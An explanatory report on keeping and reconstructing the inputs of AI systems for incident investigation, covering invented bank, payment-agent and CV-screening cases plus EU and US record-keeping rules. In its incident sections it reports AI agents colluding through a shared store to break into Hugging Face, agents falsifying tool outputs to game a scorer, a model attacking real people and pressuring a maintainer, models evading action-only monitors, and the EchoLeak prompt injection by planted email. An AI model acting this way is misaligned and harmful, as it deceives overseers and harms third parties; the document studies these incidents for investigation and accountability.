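Encryption can avoid this problem. The software encrypts each customer's records with a separate key, stores the keys in another system, and calculates the hash chain from the encrypted text. When the bank has to erase a customer's records, it deletes that customer's key. The encrypted text stays in the log and in every backup, but nobody can read it. The hash chain remains valid because the encrypted text has not changed.

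This works only if no copy of the key survives, so the bank needs to know where it backs up its keys and how quickly those backups expire. It also has to find any readable copies, such as a search index or a file that an employee exported during an investigation. If someone mentioned in a customer's conversation asks for erasure, deleting the customer's key would erase the whole conversation. Giving each piece its own key avoids this and takes little storage. The agent in the storage example would need 100 keys of 32 bytes each, or 3.2 kilobytes per run, though the bank would still have to find the piece that mentions that person.

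### How much to keep

The best argument for keeping everything is that nobody can predict which inputs will matter. A company can delete a record later, but it can't recreate one it never kept. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own. They also cite aviation and healthcare, where investigators collect extensive data on near misses as well as accidents and look for patterns across many cases. A company that keeps only the calls users complain about has nothing to compare them with. Text also costs little to keep, as the arithmetic shows.

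The best argument for keeping little is that any stored conversation can leak, and the people in it bear most of the harm. Cox (2026), in *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data*, reported that many users' Claude chats were appearing in Google's search results. A store of complete inputs would also hold the files and emails behind such chats. A company may also lose control of what it keeps, as when a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had asked it to delete. Ramsden and Loring add that keeping more records gives opponents more material to demand in a lawsuit. Companies have a selfish reason to make that argument, but this does not make the privacy argument wrong.

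Keeping everything is easier to justify where an AI system can cause serious or irreversible harm than where most errors are trivial and users share a lot of private information. The periods in the table are suggestions, and any legal duty to keep or delete data overrides them.

| Use | Complete inputs | Afterwards | After a complaint or safety alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, translation, games | 30 days | Versions and times for six months | Hold the conversation |
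| Companionship, mental health | 30 days, with a key for each user and very few readers | Versions and times, without user identifiers | Hold the conversation and tell the user, unless that would be unsafe |
| Customer service, such as the bank's chatbot | Six months | Versions, times and keyed hashes for two years | Hold the conversation and a sample of calls with the same prompt and documents |
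| Agents that spend money or change computer systems | One year | Actions, versions and approvals for several years | Hold the whole task, including subagents' calls |
| Decisions about credit, jobs or medical care | Until the time for challenging the decision has passed, and at least six months | The decision, versions and approvals for as long as the decision has effects | Hold everything that contributed to the decision |

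How long to keep records is hardest to decide when people use chatbots for companionship or mental health support. A leaked conversation could ruin someone's life, but if the record is deleted, a family might never learn what a chatbot told a person in crisis. Thirty days is short for a family that may not find the conversation for months. A company could let users choose a longer period, and it should preserve a conversation as soon as its safety software detects a risk to someone's life, without waiting for a complaint.

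## Reconstructing an incident from the record

Once a company has stopped deleting the relevant records, someone has to work out from them what went wrong. Several explanations usually fit the same outcome, and an investigator who starts with a favourite can easily find support for it. Working in this order makes that less likely:

1. Freeze deletion.
2. Fix the time span.
3. Collect records from every party.
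4. Rebuild the received input of each relevant call, as far as the records allow.
5. Mark where each part of the input came from.
6. Write down the rival explanations.
7. Replay the call with one part changed.
8. State what the evidence can't establish.

In an invented example, a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. On 3 November 2026, a clerk types "Please pay the invoices due this week", and the agent makes 24 model calls and pays six invoices. One, for €18,400, has the timber supplier's name on it, but a fraudster sent it and receives the money. The company finds out on 19 November, when the supplier tells the clerk it never issued the invoice.

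The incident has five possible causes, each of which would need a different fix. The clerk's request may have told the agent to skip its checks, or the system prompt may have lacked a rule against such payments. A retrieved document may have misled the model, or a tool result may have been missing an important line. Finally, the model may have had all the information it needed and made the payment anyway.

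### Preserving and collecting the records

The furniture maker has 14 days left to ask its model host for a copy of the inputs, because the host deletes them after 30 days. The furniture maker also has to copy the system prompt, the supplier register and the agent's settings before anyone corrects them.

Repairs can destroy evidence. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes an example at OpenAI in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents had been leaving each other messages in an internal software store. In July 2026, while fixing a security hole, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. Shortly afterward, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

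The period under investigation should start before the payment. Here it runs from 12 October, when an engineer last changed the agent's settings, to 19 November, when the company suspended the agent. That period includes 27 October, when the false invoice arrived, and any other payments that the same fault may have affected. The investigator also has to convert all times to one time zone, since the payment appears in the agent's log at 09:14 UTC and in the bank's records at 10:14 local time.

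The investigator also needs records from outside the application and the host. The email provider has the fraudster's original message with the sender's full address, the supplier register has a log of the agent's lookups, and the bank has a record of the payment. These overlap, so a discrepancy between two parties' records of the same event may reveal a fault in one of the logs.

Even a company searching its own files can miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had entered real systems during tests. The scan found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, and Anthropic noticed the omission only while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first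 pass had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

### Finding the line that decides

The model requested the payment in call 17, so the investigator first reconstructs the input to that call. The table lists each possible cause with the relevant line of the record.

| Possible cause | Line in the record | What the model received | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | User's message | "Please pay the invoices due this week" | The clerk did not tell the agent to skip checks |
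| System prompt | Version 12, full text | "Look up each supplier. Never pay one with a hold." | The rule was there |
| Retrieved document | Email found by inbox search | "We have changed banks. Our new account ends in 4471." | The claim was false, and it came from the fraudster |
| Cut-off tool result | Supplier lookup, 4,000 of 5,200 characters sent | The supplier's old account and payment terms | The missing part contained a hold |
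| The model | The whole input and the response | No hold anywhere | The model can't have ignored a hold it never received |

The fourth line shows whether the model overlooked a warning or was never shown it. On 29 October, a bookkeeper had added "HOLD: new bank details not confirmed by phone" near the end of the supplier's entry. Since 12 October, the scaffolding had been cutting tool results at 4,000 characters without marking the cut. If the company had logged only the full result, the model would have seemed to break a clear rule, while a log of just the shortened result would have left the investigator unaware of the hold.

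The origin of each part matters too. Call 17 also contained a note that the model had written in call 15: "No hold. Supplier has confirmed new account." The second sentence was based only on the fraudster's email. Someone who read the note without tracing it might conclude that an employee had checked the account.

### Replaying with one part changed

The record shows that the hold was missing. A replay with the hold added can test whether the model would have stopped, which the record alone can't show.

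The investigator restores the hold in call 15, where the email and the lookup result both entered the input, and lets the model continue from there. The model wrote its note in response to that call, so if the investigator restored the hold only in call 17, the input would also contain the model's own statement that there was no hold. To test a different request or system prompt, the investigator reruns the whole task, since both were present from the beginning. A dummy payment tool records the model's payment calls without moving any money.

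Because the same input can produce different outputs, the investigator runs each version 20 times. These results are invented:

| Version | Runs in which the agent paid |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 18 of 20 |
| Clerk asks the agent to check each invoice | 17 of 20 |
| System prompt forbids accepting new bank details by email | 2 of 20 |
| Fraudster's email removed | 4 of 20 |
| Full lookup result restored | 0 of 20 |
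| Nothing changed, but a different model | 15 of 20 |

Switching to the other model would have made little difference, since the difference between 18 and 17 could easily be chance. Three of the other changes each prevent most of the payments, so there is no single cause. The email gave the model a reason to pay, and the cut removed the hold that should have stopped it. A stricter system prompt would also have helped, but the existing rule would have been enough if the hold had reached the model. The company should repair the cut first, because it can't stop fraudsters from writing to it.

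Zero payments in 20 runs does not mean that the model would never pay with the hold in its input. If it paid 14% of the time, 20 runs without a payment would still happen about one time in 20:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The investigator's report should also list what remains unknown. The host may have changed its hidden instructions since 3 November, in which case the replays used a slightly different input from the original. If the host had withdrawn the model, the investigator could not have run the replays. The company could then say that the hold was missing, but not that its absence changed the outcome.

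### EchoLeak and the limits of public information

The planted email mentioned earlier fooled Microsoft 365 Copilot through a flaw called EchoLeak, listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. The attack required no action from the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

Ezell and colleagues use the incident to test how much can be reconstructed from public information. The advisories showed that the malicious request arrived through an inbox Copilot could read, and that the scaffolding caught neither the instructions coming in nor the confidential data going out. They did not explain why the model complied. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Clearer labels on outside text might fix the first problem but would probably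 do little about the second.

To decide between these explanations, Ezell and colleagues want logs of the email as Copilot took it in, the intermediate prompts and the outputs. The intermediate prompts would matter most for reconstructing the input, because they could show whether the application had marked the email as coming from a stranger. Investigators would also need the model's reasoning, and the documentation and change logs for Microsoft's defences and its patch. Without these records, an outsider can list the rival explanations but cannot reconstruct the input. The outsider also cannot tell whether the patch removed the weakness or only blocked some of the emails that exploit it.

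Public databases of AI incidents have the same problem on a larger scale because they depend on news articles and voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents that involved the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A database without that detail could list both under the same cause.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

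Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had far more evidence. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through the shared software store, and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reconstructs the events, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. OpenAI also let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices.

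METR received 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. Most were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. METR also received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long.

OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but this set was badly incomplete. To test it, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could initially trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the original set contained about 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple search for any agent that had touched the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found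 the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. Any investigator with two independent records of the same events can run this check, and METR's experience suggests doing it before drawing conclusions.

The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. METR looked for moments when an agent learned the time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times in between. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. A timestamp on every call would have made this work unnecessary.

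METR relied heavily on tracing messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them. Once an agent read a message, the text became part of its input. Each agent's original task was to solve its exercise in one specified way, but on the board agents also found requests and assignments from other agents, which METR thinks they may have taken as instructions. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed them on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. An investigator with only those nine agents' original prompts could not have found where the work came from.

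Names on the board were not always reliable. One agent posted under another's name by accident, and at least 19 agents later published cryptographic keys for signing their messages. METR could usually identify the real author because it had the transcripts as well as the board.

More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had falsified. The agents wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed a way to list one command while running another. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, though it could have missed subtler uses. The transcripts still accurately recorded the model's input in these places, because the model did receive the false output, but they misrepresented what the computer had done. A company that relies on transcripts to establish both what the model received and what the computer did therefore needs a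 separate log of tool activity that the agent can't access.

METR could not replay the attack because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Instead, METR had to infer the agents' motives from their written reasoning, most of which was read by another model. That model classified 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time as interested in how the test was scored. This fits METR's conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring, but nobody could check it by giving the same model the same input without the scoring problem and seeing whether it still attacked.

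Reading the transcripts was another weak point. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check properly. It missed data and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading. But without the model, three people could not have got through the material in six days.

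Other gaps came from the records and from the terms of the investigation. METR estimated that resets of the agents' computers had erased the records of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. OpenAI copied the board only after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, so METR considered it unlikely but possible that the copy contained later edits. METR never learned why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using such boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR's account of who did what during the main attack is well supported, but its account of why they did it is less certain.

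### The UK institute's replays

The model in the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) incident was still available, so the institute could do what METR could not. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The incident caused no real-world harm.

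*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the model in simulated copies of the original exercise. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The rate should have fallen if the model attacked because it thought the people were part of the exercise, as its reasoning suggested. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues judged its reasons for treating the people as simulated to be invalid, and they found similar results in other companies' models.

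A lack of information therefore does not seem to explain the attacks. However, the people in the replays were simulated, so the added sentence was false and the model may have discounted it. Its answers to the direct questions make this less likely but don't rule it out, because asking a question also changes the input. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the lower rate may not carry over to real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning. That seems right, since Mythos 5 used the same reasoning in July, when the people were real.

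In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's input included the false statement that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. An input record would preserve that statement, so investigators could identify it as a possible cause. It would also preserve signs that the surroundings were real, which Anthropic concluded the models had discounted.

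### What the input cannot explain

Both METR and UK AISI relied partly on reasoning that the models had written out, which may become harder to do. In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. If the furniture maker's model had written no note in call 15, the investigator would still have had the input, the payment request and the replays. This evidence doesn't depend on the model's account of its reasons, so it becomes more important as that account gets shorter, but it can't fully replace the account. When UK AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to evade a monitor that saw only their actions.

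Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its answer. The note in call 15 suggests that the model relied on the email, but the replay without the email is better evidence of whether it did.

A complete input record and enough replays can establish which parts of the input made a difference, but not why the model gave a stranger's email so much weight. Explaining that would probably require examining the model's internal workings and its training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already called for investigations into how an agent's motives arise from training and deployment, but METR's agreement with OpenAI left out the training question. The furniture maker can repair its software without an explanation, but the model's developer needs one to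 predict whether the model will give other strangers' emails the same weight.

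## What European law and the draft logging standards require

The furniture maker could trace its payment because it had kept complete inputs, but European law probably would not have required it to keep them. The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component of regulated products. Neither paying invoices nor answering a bank customer's questions about a disputed payment seems to be a listed use.

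The main duties fall on the provider, which places a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Some commentary uses the article numbers from the 2021 proposal, where the current Articles 19, 26(6) and 73 were Articles 20, 29(5) and 62.

| Provision | Who has to act | Duty | Does it require the input itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12(1) and (2) | Provider | Build a system that can record events automatically | Not expressly |
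| Article 12(3) | Provider of a remote biometric identification system | Make the system record at least four specified items | Yes, for searches that led to a match |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs for at least six months | Only if the logs contain it |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs for at least six months | Only if the logs contain it |
| Article 73 | Provider | Report and investigate serious incidents | No, though an investigation may need it |

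### Events and inputs in Article 12

*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, or that help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use. For most systems, the article does not specify which fields to log. It does not mention prompts, retrieved documents or the text that a model received.

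Under a narrow reading of Article 12, a log need only record that the system received a document at 10:15 and gave it a score. Article 12(3) supports this reading because it mentions input data for only one kind of system, and lawmakers could have used the same words for the others. Under a broader reading, the log must contain whatever the purposes in Article 12(2) require. A log that doesn't show whether a model misread a rule or received the wrong one does little to identify a risk. The narrow reading fits the wording better, but a provider that relies on it risks a regulator finding that its logs do not serve those purposes.

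Even an explicit duty to keep input data would not settle which version to keep, because the Act has no separate terms for user input, assembled input and received input. It defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by an AI system", on the basis of which the system produces an output. The system includes the application as well as the model. A company that kept an uploaded file could therefore argue that it had kept the input data, even if its software had dropped half the text before the model received it.

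### Biometric systems and the input that led to a match

Article 12(3) applies to systems that identify people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. It does not apply to software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

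Suppose the police lawfully run such a system at a railway station for four hours. It compares 30,000 faces with a watchlist and reports six matches. The log must include the input data for those six, so an investigator can judge whether each match was reasonable. It need not include the other 29,994 faces, so an investigator can't use it to find out whether the system missed someone on the watchlist. This limit is sensible because nearly all of those faces belong to people of no interest to the police.

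Under the definitions in the draft European logging standard, the input to a biometric comparison can be a sample, such as a photograph, or a set of features that software extracted from it. An investigator could use the features to repeat the comparison but could not see from them that the face was blurred. If the police add and remove people from the watchlist every day, its name alone would not show who was on it when the search was run. A useful log would contain the photograph, the features and the version of the watchlist.

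### How long companies have to keep the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, but at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

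Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, which usually do not include the model host's copy of the input it received. If the host deletes that copy after 30 days, neither the application's provider nor its customer breaches the six-month rule. Article 25(4) partly remedies this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use that agreement to require the host to report any changes it makes to the input.

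Deployers also depend on the provider's design. An employer can keep everything a hiring tool records and still have no record of the inputs, because the tool never logged them. Authorities can demand access to the logs under Article 21, but those logs would also lack the inputs.

### What Article 73 requires after a serious incident

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* reproduces the rules on serious incidents. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

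The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is generally 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

Evidence can be deleted before those deadlines pass. If a provider learns of an incident 20 days after the model call and takes the full 15 days to report it, the authority hears about it on day 35, five days after a host that keeps data for 30 days would have deleted its copy.

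The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities, though it does not need their permission, before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article treats corrective action as part of the investigation, so this limit probably applies to repairs too. In an application built on a language model, such changes could include replacing the system prompt, rebuilding the search index or switching to another model version. When OpenAI replaced its agents' software store in July 2026, the repair erased the agents' messages, which is the kind of loss this rule could prevent.

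Article 73 does not mention scheduled deletion of logs, so a provider could leave the system unchanged while an automatic process deleted the inputs. It also does not require the provider to include the input in its report. But a provider can hardly establish whether its system caused the harm without knowing what the model received, so in practice Article 73 gives a stronger reason to keep inputs than Article 12 does.

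In September 2025, the European Commission released draft guidance and a template for reporting serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) explained that the guidance clarifies what counts as a serious incident and how the duty to report one relates to reporting under other EU laws. *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, lists early warning, accountability and timely corrective measures among the guidance's purposes. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so providers have only the draft to work from.

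### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were due to apply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the changes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text of the Act.

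| Kind of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms the new dates. Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect before December 2027, because it binds providers of high-risk systems and the rules for those systems have been postponed.

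Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must write the same requirements, including those in Articles 12, 19 and 73, into the separate regulation on machinery.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments are largely cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. That seems fair for logging. Although the extra 16 months give the standards bodies a chance to finish their work, Article 12 still doesn't specify what a hiring tool's log should contain.

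### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most chatbots and agents. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. The final voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how providers can do this.

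The Code is more explicit about inputs than Article 12. A signatory's account of a serious incident should include a root-cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The account should also cover the chain of events and any related patterns the provider found while monitoring the model. Signatories keep this documentation for at least five years. The reporting deadlines resemble those in Article 73, plus a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

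But the Code requires this analysis only after a serious incident, and signatories provide the information to the best of their knowledge. It does not require them to store every prompt in case one occurs. A host that had deleted the inputs on schedule, or that under a zero data retention agreement had never stored them, could comply by reporting what it still knew.

Authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the rules the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has formally requested and then listed in its Official Journal. Complying with the Code does not give a provider this presumption. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

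In July 2026, as enforcement approached, OpenAI explained how its safety practices follow the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One possible gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models a company uses for research before release, and most of the agents in that attack ran on an internal research model.

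### The two draft standards

Providers of high-risk systems are waiting for two standards on logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes how an AI system should record events. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on that technical foundation and connects it to Article 12. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), this link to the law can lead to a presumption of compliance.

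Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 seems to have been published by early December 2026. In June, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed both as under development. In October, the European Parliament's timeline listed only one published standard for the Act's high-risk rules, on quality management. In mid-November, *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, still listed the German version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project.

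The ISO/IEC text on public preview is the 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which may differ from the final draft. Under this draft, logs "can" include input data, outputs, decisions and error messages. In standards, "can" marks only a possibility, while requirements use "shall". Possible sources of information include communication between the system and its components, which would cover the request an application sends to a model. They also include the use of stored or external data, which would cover retrieved documents. A log with all of this could come close to an input record, but the draft does not require one.

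The draft requires the provider to consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events to log. The provider must also explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. The draft comes closer to requiring that inputs be logged where it provides that "inputs or outputs relevant to event detection shall be logged" often enough to manage the risk. But this applies only to events the provider has chosen to detect, and the word "or" may allow the provider to log only the output.

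VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists the information that a log should contain under the draft, including error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallback mechanisms, timestamps and component identifiers. An entry for each fallback would help an investigator find out when one model replaced another. But most of the list concerns errors that the software detects, and an application can drop part of a document without triggering an error.

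The European draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, or the absence of an expected change. According to the public preview of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, events can include changes in sensor readings, connected systems' inputs, accuracy, security status and data quality. Several examples, such as a temperature reading or a device that switches from "on" to "off", suit industrial equipment better than a system that reads text. Logging a change in a thermometer's reading also records the input, but logging "new document received" for a language model does not show what the document contained.

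The draft also explains that, for traceability under Article 12, someone should be able to reconstruct from the logs how the system functioned, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is less demanding than reconstructing the input of a particular call. A system can meet both conditions and still give one person a badly wrong answer.

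Some of the draft's requirements are stricter than the Act's. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the provider has to keep logs until people can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months. The draft also includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. Providers are supposed to choose these events through a risk management process, for which the draft relies on prEN 18228, another European standard that was still unfinished in July.

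The database entry for prEN 18229-1 gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the rules for listed uses apply. The standard could come out sooner. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that the two European standards bodies allowed delayed AI standards to skip the formal vote after a positive comment stage, with comments from that stage going into the next version. If they use this procedure for the logging standard, a request to require complete inputs might not affect the first edition. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman called for more transparency in how these bodies develop AI standards.

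### What a compliant log could omit about a CV

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. In an invented example, a software company sells a tool that scores CVs with a hosted language model. A warehouse operator uses it to hire a shift supervisor, who must have a first-aid certificate.

On 14 March 2028, an applicant uploads a two-column CV. The certificate is in the narrow right-hand column, which the text extraction software drops without reporting an error. The model scores the CV 41 out of 100, below the employer's threshold of 60, and a recruiter confirms the rejection. The table shows a log that could plausibly satisfy Article 12 and both drafts.

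| Step | Entry in the log | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Application number, time, PDF received | The file |
| Text extraction | Completed, no error | The extracted text, without the certificate |
| Request to the model | Tool version 5.2 and model name | The system prompt, job requirements and final input |
| Processing by the host | Response received | Any change the host made to the request |
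| Score | 41, below the threshold | The information on which the model based the score |
| Human review | Recruiter's identifier, rejection confirmed | Whether the recruiter opened the original CV |

The applicant complains in May. The employer still has the original PDF in its recruitment files, and the certificate is clearly visible. With only that file and the log, an investigator would probably conclude that the model had overlooked the certificate. The software company might change the prompt or switch to another model, and the tool would keep rejecting qualified people with two-column CVs.

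Running the CV through the tool again might not reveal the fault. If the company had updated the extraction software in April, the new version might extract both columns, and the model might give the same CV 78 points. The investigator could mistake the change in score for ordinary variation in the model's answers. The text extracted in March would have shown that a column was missing.

The log could still be sufficient under the European draft's account of traceability, even though it would not explain why this person was rejected. It would establish that the tool matched the version on the market, which had the same faulty extraction, and that the employer used the tool for its intended purpose.

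Whether the drafts would have required a better log depends on the provider's risk assessment. If the software company had identified lost text as a hazard, it would have had good reason to log each CV's extracted length and any missing sections. A missing section could count as an expected change that did not occur. But if nobody had thought of two-column CVs, the company would have had no particular reason to log any of this. Investigators often need evidence about faults that nobody foresaw, and choosing events by risk is less well suited to those. The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. Reassessing the list of events in May would help later applicants but would not recover the text that the model received in March.

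The fault may not count as a serious incident either. Losing text from a two-column CV does not in itself breach fundamental rights, but it could if, for example, a job centre for disabled people gave all its clients that template and the tool therefore rejected them more often than others. The employer would need the extracted texts to find the pattern, because low scores alone could equally mean that these applicants were less qualified.

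Storing every input creates more copies of personal information, but the employer usually holds the CV already, and access to the extracted text can be restricted as tightly as access to the CV. If the final input for each CV is 5,000 tokens long, the inputs for 100,000 applications take up about 2 gigabytes, which costs three cents a month to store at the price used earlier.

An employer buying such a tool should therefore make sure the contract requires it to record the extracted text, the final input and any changes the host reports. An applicant who asks for an explanation, or who sues under the EU's product liability rules, will depend on the same records.

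## What United States rules ask companies and agencies to keep

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 12 of the AI Act. Employers have to look to state employment rules, police departments to a law about police reports, and stockbrokers to securities regulation. Companies in every industry have also had a more general reason to keep records since 3 December 2026, when the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to ask whether a company can account for what its AI did.

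### A "reliable account" for prosecutors

The Department of Justice (2026) described its memorandum as guidance for evaluating corporate compliance programs, the arrangements companies make to prevent and detect crime. Prosecutors consider these programs when deciding whether to bring charges. The guidance covers companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, points out that the definition is broad enough to include many ordinary business tools. The definition presumably includes the bank's chatbot and the furniture maker's payment agent.

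Under the fifth of the memorandum's six principles, prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI did, and of what the people around it ordered, decided, warned about and did themselves. According to Robinson, the sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began. Prosecutors should also ask whether zero data retention, under which the model host does not store prompts and outputs, was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence.

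None of this is a new legal duty. According to its cover page, quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the guidance does not require any particular "technology, testing method, recordkeeping procedure or compliance structure". A company that keeps no prompts has not broken a rule, but it may have little to show a prosecutor who is deciding whether its controls worked.

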